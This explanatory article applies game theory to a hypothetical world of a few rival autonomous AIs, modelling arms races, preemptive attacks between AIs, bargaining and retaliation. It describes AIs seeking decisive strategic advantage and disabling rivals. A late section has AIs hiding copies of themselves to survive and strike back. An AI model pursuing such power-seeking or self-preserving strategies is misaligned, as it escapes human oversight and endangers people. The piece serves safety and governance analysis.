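# AI oligopoly: game-theoretic models of a world with a few rival AIs

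## What is an AI oligopoly?

An AI oligopoly is a possible future in which a small number of separate AI systems, roughly equal in power, compete and bargain with one another, and none of them controls the rest. In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge speculated about this future as a middle case between two extremes. One extreme is a world that a single AI controls. The other is a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many AIs, which might form an orderly market society or might fight over every scrap of energy. He described the oligopoly as a handful of distinct AIs in a "semi-stable equilibrium". In a talk a month earlier, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026), he distinguished only "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism". An oligopoly is a form of polytheism with few AIs, whereas he asked his audience to imagine one with trillions.

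An AI oligopoly is a world in which a few rival AIs make the strategic decisions themselves. The word "oligopoly" normally describes a market with few sellers, and people who worry about concentration in AI usually have companies in mind, where people make the decisions and AI is the product. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, for instance, calls for a balance of power in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest, and mentions oligopoly alongside a single company. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a world of rival AIs in *The Polarity Problem*, which asks whether one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) will shape the future or several will, through their cooperation and conflict. Either kind of oligopoly can exist without the other. If three companies dominate the market and their AIs do as they are told, only the companies form an oligopoly.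 A single company might start an oligopoly of AIs if it lost control of two powerful AIs with different aims.

### One AI, a few, or very many

A world controlled by one AI is an example of a singleton, which Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would also be a singleton. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

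So the number of AIs is not enough to determine whether a world is an oligopoly. Even a thousand AIs form a singleton if they are under one authority that none of them can defy, whereas three AIs with nobody above them do not.

In much of this literature, an AI becomes a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take complete control. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines this advantage more strictly, requiring the leader to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Merely being the strongest AI falls well short of that. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open. If he is right, an AI oligopoly would be temporary, though it could last a long time.

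A scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world is usually called multipolar. Raemon and Dakara define the term this way in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, and point to the discussion in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This definition covers any number of AIs from two to trillions. Scholars of international relations more precisely call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more centres of power. The EA Forum's entry on polarity describes both usages. The difference between two and three will matter a good deal, because a third rival can tip the balance between the other two. Neither usage implies that humans keep any power. Carlsmith (2022) pointed out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that humans could lose all their power to many competing systems as well as to one.

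Millidge puts the small-number case in its own category because it calls for different methods. An analyst can model a few players individually with direct game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For very many players, the tools that economists and evolutionary biologists use on large populations work better. In *Superintelligence 17*, her notes on Bostrom's book, Grace makes the related point that forecasting a multipolar world requires information about how the agents interact, which isn't needed to forecast a singleton.

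Economists draw the same distinction in ordinary markets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a firm under perfect competition can treat other firms as a passive part of its surroundings, and a monopolist facing many small customers has no competitor to watch. Each can work out its best course alone. With three sellers, the best price for each depends on what the other two will charge, and they are making the same calculation. Similarly, a singleton has no equal whose moves it must predict, and one AI among trillions can take prevailing conditions as given. But one AI among four has to consider how the other three will respond to each new weapon or data centre it builds.

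No specific number separates "a few" from "very many", and Millidge describes a sliding scale. A workable test for "a few" is whether one player's choice noticeably changes what is best for the others. Game theory also covers large populations through its evolutionary branch, which studies the proportions of different types of player rather than the decisions of particular players.

### A game with two players

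In game theory, a game is any situation in which at least one agent must anticipate the responses of others to do well. The agents are called players. A strategy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the player might face. A payoff is a number used to rank an outcome for one player, where higher is better.

In this example, two rival AIs, A and B, must each choose whether to arm or disarm without knowing the other's choice. Each AI's best outcome is to be armed while its rival is unarmed, because it could then dictate terms (payoff 4). Its second-best outcome is for both to disarm and spend nothing on weapons (3), and its third is for both to arm (2). Its worst outcome is to be unarmed while its rival is armed (0). In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

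| | B arms | B disarms |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A disarms | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by disarming. If B disarms, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by disarming. Arming is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates disarming. The table is symmetrical, so B reasons the same way, and both arm and get 2 each.

This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. If A gave up its weapons while B kept them, A's payoff would drop from 2 to 0. Both AIs prefer mutual disarmament to this outcome, but it is not an equilibrium, because either AI could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by arming in secret.

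The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in which two arrested robbers choose whether to confess. Promising beforehand to disarm does not help, because nothing punishes an AI that breaks its promise. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. Openness alone does not help either. If A disarms first and B sees it, B still gets 4 by arming and only 3 by disarming, so B arms. A can foresee this, so it arms at the start.

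How much of this applies to real AIs depends on whether their payoffs follow the same pattern. If defence is easy, weapons bring little even against an unarmed rival, and both 4s in the table might drop to 2.5. Mutual disarmament would then be a Nash equilibrium, since arming alone would take an AI from 3 down to 2.5. Mutual arming would remain one too, and the AIs might settle on either, depending on what each expects of the other. This second game is more typical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most games in which the players' interests are not directly opposed have more than one equilibrium, and the prisoner's dilemma is unusual in having a solution that can be found so mechanically.

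A two-player game is zero-sum if one player can gain only by making the other worse off. It is often loosely called positive-sum if some outcomes leave both players better off than others do. Which kind of game two AIs are in depends on what they want. If each cares only about its share of total power, the game is zero-sum and no treaty can benefit both. Neither would object to a war that destroyed half of everything but left their shares unchanged. If they care about absolute amounts of energy or material, both can gain by trading and by not fighting. Millidge adds that two single-minded AIs, such as one that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staplers, may have less to offer each other than people do, because people want many things at many times.

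In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and each can base its choices on what the others did before. Suppose the numbers in the original table are quantities that can be added across rounds, and that B will disarm as long as A does but will arm forever once A arms. By arming, A gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3), so it is behind after two more rounds. This argument works only if the players don't know which round will be the last. In a known final round, A would have nothing left to lose, so both would arm. Restraint in the round before would then earn nothing, so both would arm in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

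A coalition is a group of players who act together against, or without, the others. Suppose three AIs hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent of all resources, and that strength in a fight adds up. The largest can beat either of the others alone, but the two smaller ones together have 60 per cent and can beat it. Millidge writes that being "more powerful than anybody" is a long way from being "more powerful than everybody". Three players can also bargain when the total is fixed, because two of them can always form a coalition and gain at the third's expense.

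### What counts as one rival

In game theory, a player can be a person, a bee, a firm or a country. On one common interpretation, a player only has to behave in ways that consistently make some outcomes more probable than others. An AI can meet that condition whether or not it is conscious. It is harder to decide what counts as a single AI, because the same software can run in many places at once.

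In these models, a rival is an AI together with all the copies that act for the same goals. A million copies that share information and work toward one end count as a single player. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of Millidge's talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, describes an AI that obtains more chips and runs more copies of itself, which then go after more resources. This growth makes the rival stronger but doesn't change the number of rivals.

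Human organisations cannot grow this smoothly, because people who act on another's behalf have interests of their own. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Millidge gives the example of a pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land and then has to worry that the general wants to be pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) draws the same contrast, arguing that the goals of every part of an AI can stay aligned with those of the whole. This is only a possibility, and it takes experiments to find out how far the copies of any actual system behave as one.

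Two AIs with identical code can still be rivals. If two copies of one model each want to be in charge, their goals have the same description, but the outcome that one ranks highest the other ranks low. Two copies that faithfully serve governments hostile to each other are also rivals, as are two AIs from one company that have come to want different things. Conversely, two AIs with different makers would be one rival if they ranked all outcomes alike and followed a joint plan.

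The joint plan is required in addition to the shared ranking. In a game where two copies each receive 10 if both pick the first option, 1 if both pick the second, and nothing if they pick differently, their interests coincide completely. But both picking the second option is a Nash equilibrium, and copies that cannot communicate might get stuck there or pick different options. Bostrom uses a looser standard, under which individuals and cultures that have all come to accept the same values can together count as one "agency", even without a common command. By that standard, an oligopoly could become a singleton without fighting if its members came to want the same thing.

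The number of rivals can also change during the game. Millidge calls it cancer when parts of a large mind start to reproduce for their own sake. Distance makes this more likely, because signals need minutes to cross a mind built around a star, and a copy sent to Alpha Centauri would wait years for a reply, during which its aims might drift. AIs might also merge, by combining their weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or their goals, and perhaps separate again later, as the cells of a slime mould do. He calls this fluid agency. The games above start from a fixed list of players, so applying them to AIs means assuming that splits and mergers are rare over the period in question.

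### Two meanings of "stable"

Millidge's term "semi-stable" could mean either that the rivals all survive as separate powers or that their shares of power stay fixed. Political scientists who model the balance of power define both exactly, calling the first system stability and the second resource stability.

The three AIs with 40, 35 and 25 per cent might hold 30, 45 and 25 per cent twenty years later. The lead would have changed hands, but all three would still be there and none would command the others. Such a world could fairly be called "semi-stable" if this pattern lasts, because the same AIs remain even though their shares change.

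A Nash equilibrium guarantees neither kind of stability, because its strategies may include war. If the strongest AI does best by attacking, and the weakest can do no better than resist and lose, then neither gains by changing its strategy alone. The attack is therefore part of an equilibrium, even though it eliminates one of the rivals.

Survival and shares are also linked. The new leader has 45 per cent. With six more points it would have 51, more than its two rivals combined. If strength still adds up, no coalition could then defeat it.

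## Can the first AI disable its rivals before they can defend themselves?

An AI may not need a majority of all resources to eliminate its rivals if it can attack before they have any defences. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defense model treats this possibility as a race between the first AI's attack and the second AI's defence. They posted the paper as a draft for comments, and it doesn't seem to have been published in a journal. The Center for AI Safety's profile page, *Simon Goldstein*, names a journal for another paper by the two philosophers but none for this one.

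Each AI first goes through a takeoff. This begins when the AI comes into existence, and it ends once the AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and has the capacity to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. After takeoff, the first AI prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence, each as fast as it can. The attack permanently disables the second AI if the defence is unfinished, and fails otherwise. The model needs four lengths of time:

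- Takeoff time is the length of a takeoff, which is the same for both AIs.
- The lag is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack is ready after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI starts later, so its defence is ready after the lag plus takeoff time plus defence time. The first AI therefore wins if

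takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose that takeoff lasts 100 days, the second AI is 15 days behind the first, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The attack is ready on day 130 and the defence on day 118, so the second AI survives with 12 days to spare. If takeoff lasted 1,000 days and nothing else changed, the attack would be ready on day 1,030 and the defence on day 1,018, and the margin would still be 12 days. In this model, the speed of takeoff doesn't affect whether the first AI can disable its rivals.

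Equivalently, the first AI wins if the lag is longer than the attack time minus the defence time. If defence takes at least as long as attack, any lag is enough. If attack takes longer than defence, the second AI can survive a short lag, and slowing both down helps it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, where the first AI wins by one unit of time. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defence is ready at 126, so the second AI survives. By the same arithmetic, doubling the speed of both would make any given lag more dangerous for the second AI.

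### Putting probabilities on the durations

Nobody knows these durations for AIs that don't exist yet, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign each one a normal distribution (a bell curve) and calculate the first AI's chance of winning in two cases. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how far a duration typically is from its average.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
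|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

The first AI's margin is lag plus defence time minus attack time. With a lag of 60, the average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. If the three durations vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is √(3² + 1² + 1²), or about 3.3. A negative margin would be more than 17 standard deviations below the average, which is practically impossible. With a lag of 15, the average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4. The first AI then wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 3 times in 1,000.

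Both results depend on the small standard deviations as well as the averages. If the lag of 15 days and the attack time of 30 days each had a standard deviation of 10 days, the chance of a single winner would rise from 0.003 to about 0.2. For future AIs, the real uncertainty about these times is surely more than a few days either way.

The philosophers also offer a rougher method that needs no bell curves. The first AI is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects lags of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long as attacks might put the probability of this at 0.92. The chance of a single winner is then at least 0.92. In the remaining cases, the attack time is the longest of the three, and the result depends on whether the lag and the defence time add up to more than the attack time.

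Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defence to take longer than attack. Their evidence comes from computer security, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides spend little. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of repairing the flaw that the attacker found. But a defender that spends enough to repair 95 of the flaws will usually have repaired that one too. Two AIs fighting for survival would presumably spend heavily, so this evidence only weakly supports the view that defence takes longer.

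### When attacking is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still prefer not to fight. In a second version of the model, the first AI chooses the action with the higher expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Let p be its estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds, V the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of peace. An attack is worth pV + (1 − p)F, so the AI attacks if

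pV + (1 − p)F > N.

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by V − F gives the threshold:

p > (N − F) / (V − F).

If victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 0, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6. If failure is worth 50 instead, the threshold falls to 10/50, or 0.2. If failure is no worse than peace, the threshold is zero and the AI will attack on any chance of success. In the table above, an AI with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.2 attacks when the lag is 60 and holds back when the lag is 15.

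Failure is worse if the other AI can retaliate or refuse to trade afterwards. A refusal hurts more if each AI produces things that the other cannot make as cheaply. Raising the value of victory from 100 to 1,000, with peace still at 60 and failure at 0, lowers the threshold to 0.06. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest designing AIs with a ceiling on how much they can value any outcome, or with a strong preference for the near future, so that winning everything is worth little more than sharing. The danger that the second AI catches up and attacks later reduces the value of peace, which also lowers the threshold.

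The second AI's decision is simpler. It should defend itself even if the defence has only a modest chance of being ready in time, because being disabled is far worse than spending some resources on protection.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a nuclear standoff, but solves for the size of the prize that would justify a first strike. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation and I a loss suffered whether or not it succeeds, the prize must be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / π. With π at 0.5, I at 10 and D at 100, that is at least 120. If D is 1,000, it is at least 1,020. The paper argues that the threat of retaliation does not restrain a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human abilities), because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could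 not strike back. That may be true once the leader has won, but a leader whose attack fails still faces a working rival that could retaliate.

### Uncertain positions and additional rivals

The second AI could also attack. If the first AI is defending, this attack succeeds only if lag + attack time < defence time. While preparing, the second AI would risk an earlier attack from the first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that an AI that knows it is behind will usually defend.

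An AI might not know whether it is behind. In their appendix, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an AI that is certain six months separate it from its rival but only 50 per cent confident that it has the lead. They argue that this kind of doubt makes an attack less attractive, because the AI is less likely to succeed and more likely to be attacked itself.

A numerical example partly supports them. Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first, an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a defence takes 20. Victory is worth 100, peace or a successful defence 60, and a failed attack or being disabled 0. An AI that knows it leads will attack, because its attack is ready on day 30 and its rival's defence only on day 35. If AIs A and B each think they are equally likely to be ahead or behind, their expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

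| | B attacks | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| A defends | 30, 50 | 60, 60 |

If B defends, A gets 60 by defending and only 50 by attacking, because half the time A is behind and its attack comes too late. So mutual defence is a Nash equilibrium. But if B attacks, A gets 50 by attacking and only 30 by defending, because defence saves A only when A is ahead. So mutual attack is also an equilibrium. Peace is possible here because neither AI knows whether it is ahead, whereas an AI confident of its lead would attack. But peace still requires each AI to expect the other not to attack.

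An AI is less likely to end up alone when it has more rivals, because it has to beat every one of them. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance against each rival and the results are independent. Its chance of beating them all is 0.81 with two rivals, about 0.66 with four, and about 0.59 with five. If it attacks only when that chance is at least 0.6, it would attack four rivals but not five. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, which makes each one slower, and a failure could bring sanctions from more AIs.

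The results may not be independent, however. If all five rivals run similar software, one flaw could expose them all, and the chance of beating all five might still be close to 0.9. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour a varied population of AIs with different weaknesses. Their calculation also counts anything short of total victory as failure, although they note that disabling a few key opponents might benefit the attacker greatly. An oligopoly of six AIs could shrink to four this way without producing a singleton.

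### Assumptions that could reverse the result

Takeoff time cancels out only if it is the same for both AIs. If the second AI's takeoff is shorter, the difference is subtracted from its lag. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, the first AI wins easily if both takeoffs take equally long. If the second AI's takeoff were 58 days shorter, its defence would be ready one day before the attack. The second AI might save time by skipping safety work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two states, notes that the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. If the first AI skips safety work instead, its advantage grows.

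The cancellation also requires that nobody interferes during takeoff. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will disable a rival's threatening AI project before it can produce a weapon, and calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A slow takeoff would then matter a great deal, because it would leave the leading project exposed for longer. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the standoff requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing and to be able to sabotage it. Possible methods range from cyberattacks to destroying data centres. Humans would carry out the sabotage, but it could allow a second AI to remain a rival when it would otherwise have lost.

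Another assumption is that a single attack decides the outcome. In the formal model of *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), no attack is certain to remove anything, and an attacker can strike only rivals it has located. An AI with hidden copies might therefore survive even without a finished defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that later versions could make success a probability that depends on the two sides' relative resources. The course of takeoff would then matter again. They discuss an example of Bostrom's in which takeoff lasts a year and one project leads by six months. Each project needs nine months to reach a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, and the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. In the simple model, the resulting gap in ability has no effect on who wins, but it could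 decide the outcome if greater ability makes an attack more likely to succeed.

The model also rules out bargaining, which seems odd because a war destroys things the two sides could have divided. Suppose the payoffs are resources that the AIs can hand over. Each has 60 in peacetime, and the first AI has a 0.8 chance of gaining 100 by attacking, so an attack is worth 80 to it. The second AI could pay it 25, leaving the first with 85 and itself with 35, both better off than if they fought. But the extra resources might raise the first AI's chance of victory to 0.9. An attack would then be worth 90, more than the 85 it has, so it would take the payment and attack anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this problem will usually prevent a deal, unless trade gives the first AI enough reason to keep its word. They draw on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational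 states partly by such broken commitments and partly by each side's incentive to misrepresent its strength.

Whether it helps to keep AIs ignorant of one another's capabilities depends on whether they can make deals. Ignorance makes attackers less confident if the AIs can't bargain, but if they can, it can cause a war because the two sides may disagree about what a fair settlement would be.

### How far apart are leading AIs now?

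The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the next-longest lead as a little over three months, for OpenAI's o1. The Decoder, citing an Epoch researcher, reported that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. This median is per model, so it may include cases where a company replaced its own leading model with a newer one.

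Models whose weights anyone can download are further behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier comparison.

If the second autonomous AI arrived seven weeks after the first, it would survive only if an attack took at least 49 days longer than a defence. If it arrived four months after, the difference would have to be about 120 days. In the model, then, even a race as close as that of the past two years would leave the second AI in danger unless attacks took much longer than defences.

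But today's gaps between releases may differ from the lag in the model. Companies choose when to release their products, while the model counts time from when an AI comes into existence. Epoch AI's table gives December 20, 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and April 16, 2025 as its release date. That delay of almost four months is more than twice the median lead. A rival with an unreleased system could therefore be months further along than its released products suggest.

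The scores are also imprecise. In the same table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, has 161.00, but plausible scores for both range from about 158 to 170. Points are hard to convert into months, too. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, but Edwards and Emberson report a lag of four months.

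A general score is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could attack or defend, which also depends on its computing power, its access to other systems and the weapons it controls. The lag could shrink suddenly through theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, and a rival with enough skill and hardware could catch up by running the stolen copy. The lag could also grow if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps or if AIs that do AI research compound their leads.

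The largest gap in the evidence is how long an attack would take. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over competitors only slightly behind it, and describes the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones. A lead of 49 days is enough to win if an attack takes a week of hacking, but far too short if the attacker needs a year to build its weapons and the defender needs a month to prepare.

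## When does arming against rivals settle into a balance?

Rivals that survive the first attacks, or never make them, may go on arming against one another for years. Economists model this kind of standoff with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its share of the spoils. In the most common version, rival i puts effort gᵢ into arming and receives

share of rival i = gᵢᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ + … + g_Nᵐ),

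where N is the number of rivals. The exponent m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small advantage in effort changes the division. If A spends 60 on arms and B spends 40, the shares are as follows.

| Decisiveness m | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

Garfinkel and Skaperdas review the research on these functions in *Economics of Conflict* (2006). In one result they report, a higher m means that chance has less effect on who wins. They also point out that the formula can give either each side's probability of winning everything or the share each side gets when they divide the spoils according to strength. Each side's expected winnings are the same either way, but only the division leaves all the rivals in existence. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so there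 was no realistic value of m to look up, even for human wars.

### Guns and butter

Resources used for arms cannot be used for production. Suppose each of N identical rivals has one unit of resources and puts g into arms and the other 1 − g into production. The contest then divides their total output among them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve this "guns versus butter" model for two rivals, and the same method works for any number.

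If all the rivals arm equally, each has a share of 1/N, and total output is N(1 − g). Now let one rival spend slightly more on arms. For each small unit of extra spending, its share grows by a proportion m(1 − 1/N)/g, while total output shrinks by a proportion 1/(N(1 − g)). The rival has no reason to change its spending when the two are equal:

m(1 − 1/N)/g = 1/(N(1 − g)).

Multiplying both sides by gN(1 − g) gives m(N − 1)(1 − g) = g, and therefore

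g = m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

This is the fraction of its resources that each rival spends on arms in the Nash equilibrium.

| Number of rivals | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 8/9 |

With two rivals and m = 1, each spends half its unit on arms and ends up with 0.5. If A cuts its arming to 0.25, total output rises to 1.25 but A's share falls to a third, so it ends up with less, about 0.42. A also ends up with less if it raises its arming to 0.75, because it then gets 60% of an output of 0.75, which is 0.45.

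The balance is wasteful, though. If both rivals spent only 0.1 on arms, each would get 0.9. But A could raise its arming to about 0.35 and collect about 1.2, so low arming would not last without some way to enforce it. More rivals make the waste worse. When m = 1, total output is one unit whether there are two rivals or fifty, because total arming rises by as much as each newcomer adds.

Each rival's income is what remains after arming, 1/(1 + m(N − 1)). If a rival needs at least y to survive, the number of rivals can be no more than

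N = 1 + (1/y − 1)/m.

When y is 0.25, four rivals can survive if m is 1, seven if m is 0.5, and only two if m is 3. So in this model, arms races keep the number of rivals small by using up their resources, even if nobody wins a war.

Unequal rivals can coexist too. Suppose A has 1.2 units of resources, B has 0.8, and m is 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both put 0.5 into arms and both receive 0.5, although B started with a third less. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has more to gain from seizing output than from adding to it, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting. Higher productivity can even be a handicap. If both have one unit but A produces four times as much as B from the same resources, B puts twice as much into arms and takes two thirds of the output, because A gives up four times as much production for every weapon it makes.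 An AI that is much better than its rivals at science or manufacturing might not dominate them if its skill didn't extend to weapons.

Several of the model's assumptions favour survival. The most important is that the rivals divide the output. In a winner-takes-all contest, the same equations hold if the rivals care only about expected income, but one rival has everything after a single round. The model also covers only one period. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe research in which a rival that cares a great deal about the future chooses war, even though a settlement would leave it better off now, because victory improves its position for years afterwards.

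The number of rivals that can survive also depends on whether newcomers bring new resources. *Production Conflict Models* points out that an extra player enlarges the total in models of this kind, but not in contests for a fixed prize. If the world's resources are fixed at one unit and N rivals split them equally, each one's income is 1/(N(1 + m(N − 1))). With m = 1 and a minimum income of 0.1, three rivals could survive, compared with ten under the earlier formula. Both versions leave out the possibility that rivals pool their weapons against a common enemy, and any destruction caused by the fighting itself.

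### How rivalry without a ruler breaks down

The guns-and-butter model has an equilibrium at every value of m, partly because each rival's resources are safe and only the output is at stake. Wars are often fought over the resources themselves. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer found that rivalry with no authority above the rivals can form a lasting order, provided that decisiveness is low enough and each rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Hausken reports in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (2006) that fighting and production in Hirshleifer's model break down abruptly when decisiveness is above one.

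An example shows why m = 1 is the dividing line. Suppose A has 60 per cent of all resources and B has 40, and both always spend half of what they have on fighting. Each round's result determines their resources in the next, so the ratio of A's resources to B's is raised to the power m every round.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share, m = 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
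| A's share, m = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's share, m = 2 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

When m is below one, an accidental lead shrinks over time. When m is above one, each gain leads to further gains, and B soon has too little to live on. B might fight harder as it falls behind, but that would leave less for production.

Hirshleifer expected a failed anarchy to turn into hierarchy, with some rivals ruling others, or into "amorphy", his word for formless disorder. Hierarchy would produce a singleton if the ruler became strong enough to prevent any challenge. But weapons may still be needed under a hierarchy. In a laboratory experiment with human players, the economist John Duffy added a government tasked with maximising the producers' consumption. Predation disappeared, but people still spent much of their time on defence.

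In Hausken's model, where group members are tempted to leave the fighting to others, fighting and production remain stable even when decisiveness is above one, the opposite of Hirshleifer's result. Higher decisiveness still reduces the number of groups that can survive, and more groups can survive when fighting takes more resources. If a rival AI consists of obedient copies that act as one, it has no shirkers, so Hirshleifer's model, which predicts less stability, probably describes it better than Hausken's.

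### When both sides invest more

A balance that holds at today's level of arming may not hold at ten times that level. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel (not the economist Michelle Garfinkel, cited above) and Dafoe (2019) found that when both sides' investments grow together, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later in several kinds of conflict.

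Their cybersecurity model works like the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10 at random, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect to have 25. But if each finds 90, that number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, it is zero.

Their model of a ground invasion has the same pattern. The border has ten possible points of attack. No more than one unit of force can usefully fight at any point, and the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. With two units on each side, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points and gets 1.2 units through in total. With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 at each point, and nothing gets through.

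This reversal depends on whether the defender can eventually cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible against missiles, since interceptors would interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, about one missile can be expected to get through when 10 interceptors meet 10 missiles, and about 100 when 1,000 meet 1,000. They think swarms of defensive drones might cover the space around a target, but call this far from certain. In software, too, defenders would have to find flaws faster than new code introduces them. Rival AIs could therefore become safe from hacking while growing more exposed to missiles.

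According to the usual theory, which *Offense defense balance* (2025) summarises from the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis, arms races become fiercer and war more common as attack gets easier. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) disputes part of this. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy arming and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short, with low average losses, though it could still destroy one of the rivals.

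### The threat of retaliation

A rival can also deter an attack it cannot stop. It needs weapons, like states' nuclear submarines, that would survive the attack and could then do serious damage. This changes the calculation from the previous section, because even a successful attack now exposes the attacker to retaliation.

Suppose an AI values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0, and its attack has a 90% chance of success. Without retaliation, attacking is worth 90, so the AI attacks. Now suppose a defeated rival has an 80% chance of striking back and causing damage of 50. Victory is then worth only 60 on average and an attack is worth 54, so the AI chooses peace. If the chance of retaliation is only 20%, an attack is worth 81, so the AI attacks.

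An AI could protect its ability to retaliate by hiding copies of itself. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, then at least one of ten copies survives about 65% of the time. With thirty copies, that rises to 96%. These figures would be far too optimistic if all the copies shared a flaw. A surviving copy would also need access to weapons to retaliate.

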